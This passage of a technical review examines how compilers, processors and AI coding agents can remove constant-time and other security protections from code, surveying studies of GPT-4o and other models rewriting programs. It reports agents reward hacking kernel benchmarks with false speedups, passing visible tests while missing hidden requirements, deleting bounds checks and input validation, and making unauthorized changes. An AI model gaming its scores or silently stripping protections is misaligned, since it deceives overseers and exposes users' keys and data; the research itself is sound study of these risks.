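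A newer optimization, *value prediction*, had reached Apple's M3, M4 and A17 Pro processors by 2025. If reading a memory location keeps returning the same value, the processor predicts that the next read will too and starts the work that depends on it. If the value has changed, the processor must redo that work. The running time therefore depends on whether the new value matches the old one, even if the program uses the value only in simple arithmetic. Pornin cites attacks that already exploit this. Some Intel processors use a related shortcut and skip part of the work of a memory write that would replace zeros with zeros.

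The third rule, against using variable-time instructions on secrets, also depends on the processor. ARM's Cortex-A53 and A55 finish a 64-bit multiplication early if one of the numbers fits into 32 bits, although programmers often treat multiplication as safe. The same machine code can therefore multiply secret numbers in constant time on one processor and leak information about them on another.

### Equal cycles, unequal time

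Hertzbleed, which researchers published in 2022, can work even when a program takes exactly the same number of processor cycles for every secret. The time a program takes is

time = number of cycles ÷ clock frequency

and constant-time programming controls only the number of cycles. Modern processors adjust their frequency as they run, speeding up when they have power to spare and slowing down when they approach a limit. The power they draw depends partly on the data, for instance on how many bits change from one value to the next. Different secrets can therefore lead to different frequencies, and so to different running times.

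The researchers demonstrated this on SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They sent a server inputs that made much of the calculation work on zeros, and so draw less power, when a bit of the key had a particular value. They recovered the whole key by timing the server's replies over a network. Mathematicians broke SIKE by other means a few weeks later, so the attack matters mainly as evidence that this kind of leak can be large enough to use. A machine's owner can reduce the effect by turning off the feature that raises the processor's frequency, but this slows everything on the machine.

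### Is constant-time programming still feasible?

Pornin argues that constant-time coding is becoming "infeasible in all generality". Writing in assembly avoids compilers that recognize disguised arithmetic, but the processor may not run the machine code as written. For example, Apple's Rosetta 2 translates programs written for Intel processors to run on Apple's own.

Just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs, also have access to its data. If a program keeps encrypting with the same key, the compiler could treat the key as a constant and optimize the code for it. Nvidia has built processors that use this kind of translation internally, and programmers can't inspect the result. Pornin expects more such hidden optimizations, because manufacturers can no longer gain much speed by shrinking transistors. Manufacturers also keep their designs secret to protect their investment.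 A dependable guarantee would need cooperation at every level, from the programming language down to the circuits, which Pornin thinks is unlikely.

Some of this is a forecast. The attacks on prefetching and value prediction are real, but the example of a compiler that optimizes for one key is hypothetical. Compilers also introduce leaks less often than this argument might lead readers to expect, since Schneider and colleagues found none in most of their binaries. Testing compiled programs can catch many of the remaining leaks, but not those that depend on how a particular processor runs the machine code.

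The best reply to Pornin's argument comes from exceptions that he accepts. Intel and ARM have both defined processor modes that guarantee data-independent timing for certain instructions, although Pornin considers such cooperation unlikely in general. Programmers can also still achieve constant-time code on a simple processor such as the Cortex-M4 if they write the sensitive routines in assembly. The argument is therefore convincing for portable source code that has to be safe with any compiler on any machine, but much weaker for a program whose developers know which compiler and processor it will use.

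Pornin still recommends constant-time coding as a "best effort". It removes the largest timing differences, and an attacker may be unable to measure a remaining difference of a dozen cycles. Protocols can also help by having the server create a new key for each connection, since most timing attacks need many measurements of the same key. The server's signing key, which proves its identity, usually has to last much longer, so it remains exposed.

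## Do AI agents that optimize code break unstated security properties?

When researchers asked language models to speed up code, the models sometimes removed bounds checks and weakened error handling. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether they also undo constant-time code. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner than that on compilers. It comes from a few papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which tested short programs with models released in 2024 or 2025.

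### Ten rounds of rewriting

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what happens when a model keeps improving its own code. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten C and Java programs that did security-critical jobs such as checking login tokens or managing keys. Analysis tools and expert reviewers had initially found no vulnerabilities in them. The model rewrote each program ten times, each time starting from its previous version.

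The researchers repeated this with four kinds of prompts, which produced 400 rewritten programs. Efficiency prompts asked for speed or lower memory use, for example "Optimize this code for better performance while maintaining the same functionality." The other three kinds asked for new features, better security, or simply better code. After every round, the researchers reviewed the program by hand and ran static analysis tools, which examine code without running it.

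| Prompt | Vulnerabilities | Critical vulnerabilities | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 | 30% |
| New features | 158 | 29 | 18% |
| "Better" code | 67 | 14 | 21% |
| Security | 38 | 7 | 18% |

Feature prompts led to the most vulnerabilities, perhaps because new features need new code. Efficiency prompts led to the most critical ones. They also led to nearly twice as many vulnerabilities in total as the vague request for better code. Even the security prompts introduced 38 vulnerabilities, in some cases because GPT-4o replaced calls to a standard cryptographic library with its own code.

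About 43% of the vulnerabilities from efficiency prompts were memory-safety errors, such as writing outside the memory a program has reserved. One chain began with a secure memory-allocation function. In the first round, GPT-4o removed the function's bounds checks to improve performance. By the seventh, it had written its own memory pool, which kept using memory after releasing it.

Unlike a timing leak, a missing bounds check changes how the program responds to an out-of-range request, so a test can expose it. The only timing leak that Shukla and colleagues describe came from a feature prompt. GPT-4o added a cache to a function that validates login tokens, which created a side channel. Caching saves time, so this was an optimization even though the prompt hadn't asked for one.

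The experiment is weaker evidence about optimization than the table suggests. Shukla and colleagues didn't measure whether the programs got faster, so we can't tell whether removing the bounds checking improved speed. The loop also had no *gate*, an automatic check that each new version has to pass. Every version became the starting point for the next, even if it no longer worked. A system like PerfAgent, by contrast, rejects patches that fail the tests and keeps the fastest of the rest. The researchers recorded whether each version still worked but didn't report the results.

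The paper's 400 programs come from only 40 chains, and a flaw introduced in round 2 may still be there in round 10, so they are far from 400 independent tests. The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had none, so the increase must be relative to a later round, which the paper doesn't name.

### Defences that disappear

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs averaging 124 lines. GPT-4o again rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompts, producing 96 chains of rewrites. In 43.7% of the chains, the static analysis tool Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

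The rate was 52.8% for feature prompts, 44.5% for vague ones, 38.2% for performance prompts and 28.6% for security prompts. Asking for speed therefore did slightly less harm than asking for nothing in particular, whereas in the earlier study it did more. These rates are hard to interpret because 38.2% of the 24 chains per prompt would be 9.2 chains, so the percentages must come from some other count. The safest conclusion is that all four kinds of prompts, including those that asked for better security, made a substantial share of programs worse.

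Chen and colleagues then tested three other models, counting only vulnerabilities of critical or high severity. With GPT-5-nano, 10.5% of chains got worse, compared with 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. We can't compare these figures with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which includes minor vulnerabilities. Still, serious damage of the kind Semgrep detects was uncommon. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per program hardly changed, rising by 0.13 with GPT-5-nano and falling by 0.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 with DeepSeek-V3.

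A scanner like Semgrep looks for dangerous code, so it may not notice when protective code is gone. Chen and colleagues give three examples:

- After a request to simplify a program, the model deleted a function that validated user input. The program still built its database queries safely, so neither Semgrep nor a second scanner, CodeQL, reported a problem.
- After a request to optimize performance, the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discards errors.
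- After a request for an administrator shortcut, the model added a path that skipped the permission checks.

Only the second example came from a request for speed. The first resembles a compiler deleting a check as redundant, except that the model had no proof that the function was unnecessary.

To count such losses, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the programs from before and after the ten rounds. In an experiment with GPT-5-nano, Claude found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 12.5% of unprotected chains. Adding gates didn't lower that rate, which was 22.9% when each new version had to pass the program's tests, 20.8% when it had to pass a Semgrep scan, and 12.5% when it had to pass both.

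Chen and colleagues' figures don't support their suggestion that a model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes. GPT-5-nano added and deleted about 71,300 lines in total with the scan as a gate, compared with 72,000 with no gate and 41,000 with the tests as a gate. A simpler explanation is that neither gate checked for the missing defences, and that some of the difference is due to chance or to errors by the reviewing model. The researchers confirmed only the three examples by hand.

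Their own system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, checks for the defences themselves. Before each round, it lists the parts of the program that look critical to security, such as functions whose names start with `validate_` or that stand between user input and a database query. It rejects a new version if an essential item on the list is missing, a test fails, Semgrep finds more serious vulnerabilities than before, or the change is too large. This reduced the rate of hidden losses to 2.1%, but the system completed only 77% of the requested changes. It can protect only the defences it recognizes. The experiments included cryptographic programs, but their security checks focused on randomness and encryption settings.

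### When security stayed the same

*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models for faster code had almost no effect on its security. The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Sonnet 4 on fixing real bugs in open-source Python projects. All three models solved the same 17 of 300 bugs, and 15 of those were in Django, a web framework.

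The researchers then gave each model its own working patches and asked for new versions that improved one property: running time, memory use, maintainability or security. They counted security problems with CodeQL before and after. Of 40 patches that the models rewrote for speed, 35 had the same number of problems as before, two had more and three had fewer. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on security.

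This is evidence that a request for speed doesn't routinely make ordinary patches less secure. But these patches contained little security code for the models to damage. The original patches added 2 to 17 lines on average, depending on the model, and Django handles much of a website's security itself. A single CodeQL rule, about storing sensitive data unencrypted, flagged all the new security problems in the original patches.

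It also isn't clear how much optimizing the models did. All ten of GPT-4o's working patches for speed ran faster than its originals, but so did all nine of its working patches for maintainability. On one Django bug, the tests took 38.8 seconds with the original patch and about 14 seconds with each of the patches for speed, memory and maintainability. DeepSeek-Reasoner's patches for the same bug ran slower than its original under every prompt. These differences may be due more to conditions on the test laptop than to the code.

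All ten of GPT-4o's patches for speed used more memory than the originals, in one case 177 MB instead of 21 MB. The increase may again come from how the tests ran, rather than from the prompt's failure to mention memory, because the patches all used between 168 and 223 MB even though the originals ranged from 21 to 111 MB.

The results of the three studies are compatible. Shukla and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had models rewrite programs full of defences ten times, while Sun and colleagues started with small bug fixes and asked for one more version. Together, the results suggest that the risk is greatest when a model repeatedly rewrites code whose main purpose is security. None of the studies shows a change that measurably sped up a program and broke its security.

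### Higher scores without faster programs

Some studies select programs by measured speed when optimizing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) collected 235 kernel problems for *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and had AI agents optimize the kernels. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for *reward hacking*, or raising the score without doing what it is supposed to reward. Some submissions made a kernel appear fast in the benchmark even though it would be no faster in real use.

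Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had the same problem with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Some early runs recorded speedups of more than 1,000 times with no real improvement. The researchers added safeguards, and in the official evaluation of a kernel-writing contest, one of their kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as an established library's version. With the safeguards in place, another kernel ran about 1,100 times as fast as a slow reference program, so a huge speedup isn't a reliable sign of a false result.

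Agents can also satisfy tests without meeting the requirements behind them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests and noticeably fewer of the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two pass rates, but no model eliminated it. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

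Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although some of it may exist only because large programs are hard to get right. The hidden tests covered only what the written specification asked for. A security property that appears in neither the specification nor the tests has even less protection.

False speedups are a different problem from lost security properties. A false speedup disappears when someone measures the program properly, because the program never got faster, so benchmark designers can prevent it by improving their measurements. The early-exit tag comparison really does less work on wrong tags, so better measurement would not prevent it. Designers would have to add the missing security property to the objective.

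Numerical precision is a borderline case. A kernel that calculates with fewer digits can be genuinely faster, but it is less accurate. Lin and colleagues list this among the tricks they observed, but allow it when the results stay within a tight tolerance. That limit works because lost accuracy shows up in the outputs, whereas a tolerance on outputs can't limit a timing leak, which doesn't show up there.

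### Cryptographic code written by models

In two recent benchmarks, models often wrote flawed cryptographic code, although they were not asked to make it fast. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 150 Python tasks, each in three versions: with bad security advice, with no advice, and with explicit security requirements. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

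Depending on the model, between 56% and 89% of the programs had at least one flaw. The most common flaws were failures of authentication, such as not checking whether someone had altered a message. Explicit security requirements lowered the overall rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%. Newer models weren't safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate, and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a much smaller and older model, had the lowest. Longer programs have more places for a flaw, which may explain part of this difference.

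Manolov and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the flaws, and its judgments were about 86% accurate on 210 programs that the researchers checked by hand. The list of possible flaws included comparing secrets with Python's ordinary `==`, the same mistake as using `memcmp` on an authentication tag. But GPT-4o only read the code, and the researchers note that their benchmark can't detect vulnerabilities that require side-channel measurements.

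The second benchmark found vulnerabilities in most of the programs that compiled, but few were critical. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested 240 short encryption programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. Only 56 compiled, and the researchers' own checker found vulnerabilities in 32 of those (57%). All 32 had the same medium-severity mistake, which makes a program crash when an encryption or decryption step fails. Only two had critical flaws, one because it contained a fixed key and the other because it reused a *nonce*, a number that has to be different for every message.

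CodeQL raised two alarms on these programs, both false, and missed all the real problems. This also weakens the reassuring result from Sun and colleagues, who relied on CodeQL, although they used it on a different language and mostly on code unrelated to encryption.

The Rust programs called existing libraries for encryption, so whether it ran in constant time depended mainly on whoever wrote those libraries. Researchers would have to let a model change the cryptographic routines to learn whether it preserves constant-time execution.

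*Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Liao, Adegbija and Lysecky, 2026) comes closer to this. The researchers used GPT-4o to design circuits for four functions that FALCON, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, uses to generate keys. The circuits were for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The reported speeds come from simulation and timing analysis, because the researchers left running the system on the chip to future work. Each design took about 15 to 20 rounds of generation, testing and correction, with human guidance.

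The largest gain was a GPT-4o circuit 2.6 times as fast as the one from a conventional design tool. For this function, the tool's circuit was slower than ordinary software, while GPT-4o's was 1.9 times as fast as the software.

The researchers call constant-time execution a critical requirement. They guided GPT-4o towards circuits that always take the same number of steps and whose control flow and memory accesses don't depend on the data. But they treated constant time as "a design intent rather than a formally verified property" and didn't test the circuits for leaks. Their tests checked the outputs and whether the circuits could run at the intended clock speed. GPT-4o may well have followed the guidance, but if a later correction had broken the constant-time property, these tests wouldn't have detected it.

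Gorantala and colleagues' work with AlphaEvolve had a similar gap, but their software keeps its data encrypted throughout, so a timing leak there would have mattered less than in FALCON's key generation, which handles a private key.

### The measurement nobody seems to have made

A search of arXiv, the main archive for computer science preprints, in December 2026 found no study that gives an AI agent constant-time code, rewards it for speed, and then checks whether the result leaks. One may exist elsewhere, and AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The studies closest to the question each lack some part of the experiment:

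| Study | Models | Did the researchers ask for speed? | How did they check security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | GPT-4o | In one of four kinds of prompts | Static analysis and manual review |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | In one of four kinds of prompts | Semgrep and a reviewing model |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Claude Sonnet 4 | In one of four kinds of prompts | CodeQL |
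| Manolov and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | A reviewing model |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder | No | CodeQL and a rule-based checker |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | No leak testing |

None of these studies used a model from the second half of 2026. Newer models may know more about side channels and recognize constant-time code more often, but they may also find faster versions that older models would have missed. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models came closer to meeting the whole specification, but Manolov and colleagues' results give no evidence that newer models write safer cryptography. We can't predict from either result how a current agent would treat a masked select.

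Researchers study efficiency and security together, but they rarely test whether AI agents that optimize code break unstated security properties. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review from October, classifies studies of AI-written code by the qualities they target. It lists the experiment by Shukla and colleagues under both efficiency and security, but that experiment measured neither speed nor timing leaks.

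Agents could also affect constant-time code without editing it, by changing the compiler. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tests agents, including ones based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on writing new optimizations for InstCombine, the LLVM pass that recognizes masked selects. The agents tended to write optimizations that covered only the example in the bug report. A more general rule that recognized new kinds of masks could expose cryptographic code to timing attacks in programs the agent had never seen.

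The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could start with functions that existing tools have found to be free of leaks, have an agent optimize them with only outputs and speed as its objective, and run the same tools on every version the agent's gate accepts. They would need to examine both the new source code and the compiled program, because a compiler can introduce a leak even if the agent has kept the source constant-time. They would also need to confirm that the new versions are faster, because a result with no leaks might only mean that the agent had changed very little.

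## How far does the compiler record predict what AI agents will do?

Without a direct experiment, a prediction about AI agents has to start from the reasons why compilers remove protections, and ask whether those reasons apply to agents too. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The protection costs something that the objective rewards, such as running time.
2. Neither the score nor the checks register the protection.
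3. The optimizer's search can reach versions of the program without the protection.
4. Nothing else in the optimizer favours keeping it.

If all four conditions hold, a version without the protection scores higher and passes every check, so an optimizer that searches long enough will probably choose it. LLVM's treatment of BearSSL's table lookup meets all four. For agents, there is good evidence that ordinary checks don't detect when such protections are missing and that agents can find versions without them. How much a protection lowers the score varies a lot between protections. Agents differ from compilers most in what they know, and that knowledge might give them a reason to keep a protection that nobody asked them to keep. The compiler record is therefore a good guide to what agents could remove unnoticed, but a poor guide to how often they will remove it.

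### Negative side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the general problem long before AI agents were rewriting code for speed. Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility. The paper calls such damage a *negative side effect*. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as unimportant, so the agent may disrupt the rest for "even a tiny advantage".

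Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the way things are may already reflect what people want. That reason applies especially to a cryptographic library, where programmers have written slow-looking code on purpose.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats side effects and reward hacking as separate problems. For compilers, losing a security property is likewise a separate problem from reporting a false speedup.

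"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalizing changes to the environment as one remedy, but the result depends on how the designer measures change. For example, a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing. Software has the same problem. An early exit may change one line of source code and none of the outputs, so a penalty based on either would be small or zero.

Current agents sometimes cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous. The tasks didn't involve optimizing code, so these figures show only that an agent can complete its task and still make unauthorized changes.

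### A theorem about what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world s consists of L numbers, called attributes. A person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

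A robot changes the world to maximize a *proxy utility*, which depends on only J of the L attributes. The model assumes that the robot eventually raises the proxy utility as high as possible.

Suppose the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes. If the robot's changes settle on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one, so the state wouldn't be final.

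Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7. If the system changes both members of each pair equally, it passes through these states:

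| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, because revenue and engagement are low and raising them sacrifices little. Beyond the second row, it does harm. In the last step, the score rises by only 0.14 while diversity and well-being lose a point each, so stopping halfway would have given the best result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the work among proposals for limiting how strongly AI systems optimize.

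Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum is only sometimes a disaster, and a second theorem gives two conditions that guarantee one. First, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is. This holds for any method of search, so the theorem would apply to both a compiler and an AI agent if their situations met its assumptions.

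In the model, optimizing a proxy can still produce real improvement in two cases. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy makes each gain in score a real gain, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. A person who keeps revising the proxy can also get steady improvement if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and sacrifices omitted attributes only where doing so raises the score. An agent that edits code faster than anyone can review it would not meet the speed requirement.

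### When the protection costs nothing

The theorem assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others, which is often false for code. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) gives an example from Kyber and a similar encryption scheme, HQC. Code for both schemes divided secret numbers by a constant. At lower optimization settings, compilers used division instructions whose running time varies, which made the programs vulnerable. Compilers optimizing for speed usually replace such a division with a multiplication, which is faster and, on most processors, takes a fixed time. Rewarding an optimizer for speed would therefore not push it to bring the leak back.

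Other protections do slow programs down. In *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers*, removing branches made key generation take more processor cycles, because the program could no longer skip work. But in the libraries that Geimer and Maurice tested, preserving constant-time code slowed execution by only a few percent on average.

Safety checks can slow a program far more than masks do. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes ODeSSy, a tool that deletes run-time safety checks after proving that they can never fail. The paper reports improvements of 10% to 300%, and one matrix multiplication ran 4.14 times as fast on Apple processors. An agent could get a similar reward for deleting a check that the program needs. If the slowdown were all that mattered, agents would be more likely to delete bounds checks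 than masks. This fits the many memory-safety errors that Shukla and colleagues found after asking GPT-4o for efficiency.

A slowdown may also be too small to show up in the objective. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that timed 500 pairs of identical programs and found an average apparent speedup of 12%. With measurements that noisy, removing a mask that slows a program by 1% wouldn't reliably improve the score. An agent could still remove the mask as part of a larger rewrite that does improve it.

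Optimizers don't always measure whether a change makes code faster. LLVM added a branch to skip an XOR in Botan, even though the branch took longer than the XOR. Agents can make the same mistake if they judge speed by reading code. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes proposed by agents with 1,130 proposed by people. The agents supported their claims with benchmarks less often than people did (46.1% against 57.2%) and relied more on reasoning about the code, though the gap in benchmark use had closed by mid-2026. An agent that doesn't measure speed could remove a protection because it looks slow, even if removing it saves no time.

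Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit code better than others. Real optimizers stop early. PerfAgent, for example, makes at most five attempts. Programs also change in discrete steps, so an optimizer can't always trade a little security for a little speed. But code easily meets the requirement that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gain, since few people would exchange a server's signing key for a slightly faster signature.

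### Checks that miss the protection

*Zeppelin* (2026), on encryption software for microcontrollers, reports a leak that shows how poorly ordinary tests detect whether code runs in constant time. A conditional subtraction on secret-dependent values compiled to a branch, which ran up to 16,384 times per operation. Replacing it with a mask did not change a single bit of the output, so every known-answer test, which compares a program's outputs with expected ones, gave the same result as before. Those tests would also pass if an optimizer turned the mask back into a branch.

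AI-written GPU kernels can often lack properties that their acceptance tests don't cover. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 kernels that a public system had already accepted as replacements for existing software modules. They found that 62.1% violated at least one requirement, and 39.5% did so in a way that no allowance for rounding could excuse. The most common fault was returning an ordinary number where the original module would have returned infinity or "not a number", a marker for an undefined result. Without the test for this fault, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%.

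*KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) found similar weaknesses in six systems for checking kernels. Depending on the system, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted kernels that could be classified broke the task's rules. The sample included kernels built as test cases, so these percentages don't estimate what share of typical accepted kernels are faulty.

Neither audit measured side channels, and a model may never have written the missing behaviour. A better test of outputs would reveal most of these faults, but not a timing leak.

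Ye and colleagues require their agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, to prove that its new function equals the old one for every input, which is a much stronger check than the tests it replaces. The agent works in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, and Lean checks the proof automatically. Gorantala and colleagues wanted this kind of proof for their encryption code. The agent produced faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions. It also improved 92 functions in 17 real applications that other agents had translated into Lean. The method isn't yet ready to replace ordinary optimization, because the optimized Lean applications ran at only about 15% of the speed of the originals on average.

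Ye and colleagues write that equality with the original "specifies the behavior completely". That is true of a function's results, but the proof doesn't cover running time, so the early-exit tag comparison would pass it.

### Reaching a version without the protection

The agent in that study also found the kinds of shortcuts that break constant-time code. One of its rewrites returns immediately if an exponent is zero, instead of entering the multiplication loop. Another searches a list for an element that makes up more than half of it, and stops counting as soon as it finds one. These changes are harmless in programs that don't handle secrets, but in cryptographic code they could make the running time depend on a key.

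Agents can also make changes that a compiler's fixed set of passes cannot. The agent made one function more than 4,000 times as fast by replacing a recursive search with a table of intermediate results. With this freedom, an agent could introduce a leaking algorithm that no compiler would produce, or it could find a faster algorithm that keeps the protection.

Agents also usually write a narrower range of code than they could. Peng and colleagues found that agents and people used similar optimization strategies. This is only partly reassuring, because programmers have also used `memcmp` on authentication tags.

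### Compilers and agents compared

| | Compiler | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on changes | Must preserve the program's meaning as the language defines it | Must pass the available tests, or a proof if the system requires one |
| Kinds of changes | A fixed set of passes | Any edit, including a new algorithm |
| Repeatability | Normally produces the same code from the same source, version and settings | May produce a different patch each time |
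| Examination | Engineers can inspect and disable individual passes | Reviewers can read the patch and the agent's explanation |
| Knowledge of purpose | Ignores comments and can't tell what a mask is for | Can read comments and may know the constant-time rules |
| Where a lost protection appears | Usually only in the machine code | In the source code, before compilation |

Leaks introduced by a compiler are easier to study because compilers are repeatable. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same compiler and settings should be able to reproduce a leak that researchers have found. With an agent, finding no leak in one patch is weaker evidence about the next patch. Ye and colleagues gave their agent a fresh attempt, under the same conditions, at 54 functions it had failed to improve, and it improved 21 of them.

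Examining an agent also differs from examining a compiler. Geimer and Maurice could switch off three passes and confirm that the leaks were gone. A developer can tell an agent not to introduce secret-dependent branches, but the instruction is not guaranteed to work.

An agent's main advantage over a compiler is that it can know why the code is there, not just what it computes. It can read a comment such as "this comparison must not stop early" and leave the code alone.

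### Does knowing about a flaw prevent it?

AI systems can find timing leaks. In 2025, OpenSSL fixed one in its code for SM2 signatures on 64-bit ARM processors. AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, says it discovered the leak and calls it an "optimization-era bug" that had survived for about two years. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-9231 Detail*, the leak's reporter measured a timing signal that might reveal the private key but didn't try to recover a key over a network.

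Agents also add some protections without being asked and omit others, at least when nobody is rewarding speed. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions, using prompts that didn't specify the security settings. *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* (2026) summarizes the results. Both agents always chose password-hashing methods that are slow by design, which makes stolen passwords harder to guess. Neither agent limited how often a user could send requests, and both allowed single-character passwords.

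*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Models often leave bounds and overflow checks out of the C code they write, even though tools built on such models find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that experts have already examined.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether an agent's knowledge of security protects the code it writes. The researchers chose 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects that once had a memory-safety bug. They removed the code at each place and asked agents to fill the gap from a short description that didn't mention the bug. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure or mostly insecure. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to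 trigger the original bug.

All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of programs that built successfully and avoided the bug fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

The researchers then asked three of the agents about code that had reproduced the bug, using the prompt "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" On average, the agents identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and the agents cited other code with a similar flaw in 76.5% of their answers.

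| Agent | Identified the bug when asked for a review | Cited similar flawed code | Warned about the bug unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that an agent can write a flaw it is able to recognize. It doesn't show that the agents were aware of the flaw while writing, because the review request told them to look for bugs. An explanation given afterwards may also be wrong about the cause. The influence of the surrounding code is better established, because the researchers changed that code and kept the task the same.

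Warning agents against copying bugs or giving them a general reminder about security narrowed the gap between the two versions but still left it at 11 to 32 points. Telling them to follow the project's existing style widened it to between 39 and 55 points.

In a second experiment, with 96 web applications, the agents didn't need the neighbouring code to do their task, and its influence was much smaller. Insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure code raised it by 4.4. A warning to be careful reduced the influence of both secure and insecure code, compared with an instruction to follow the existing style.

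The study tests only whether an agent's knowledge gives it enough reason to keep a program secure, not how the agent behaves when optimizing. The agents wrote missing code rather than speeding up working code, and they got no reward for speed. The C and C++ bugs were also memory errors, which a crash can expose, rather than silent losses such as timing leaks. A reward for speed might influence agents more or less than the surrounding code does.

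The results of Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also suggest that an agent that copies the surrounding code would, unlike a compiler, tend to preserve constant-time protection in well-maintained cryptographic libraries, where most code is already constant-time. But if one agent's early exit got into the library, the next agent would have an insecure example to copy.

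## Which tools detect a lost property, and what do they miss?

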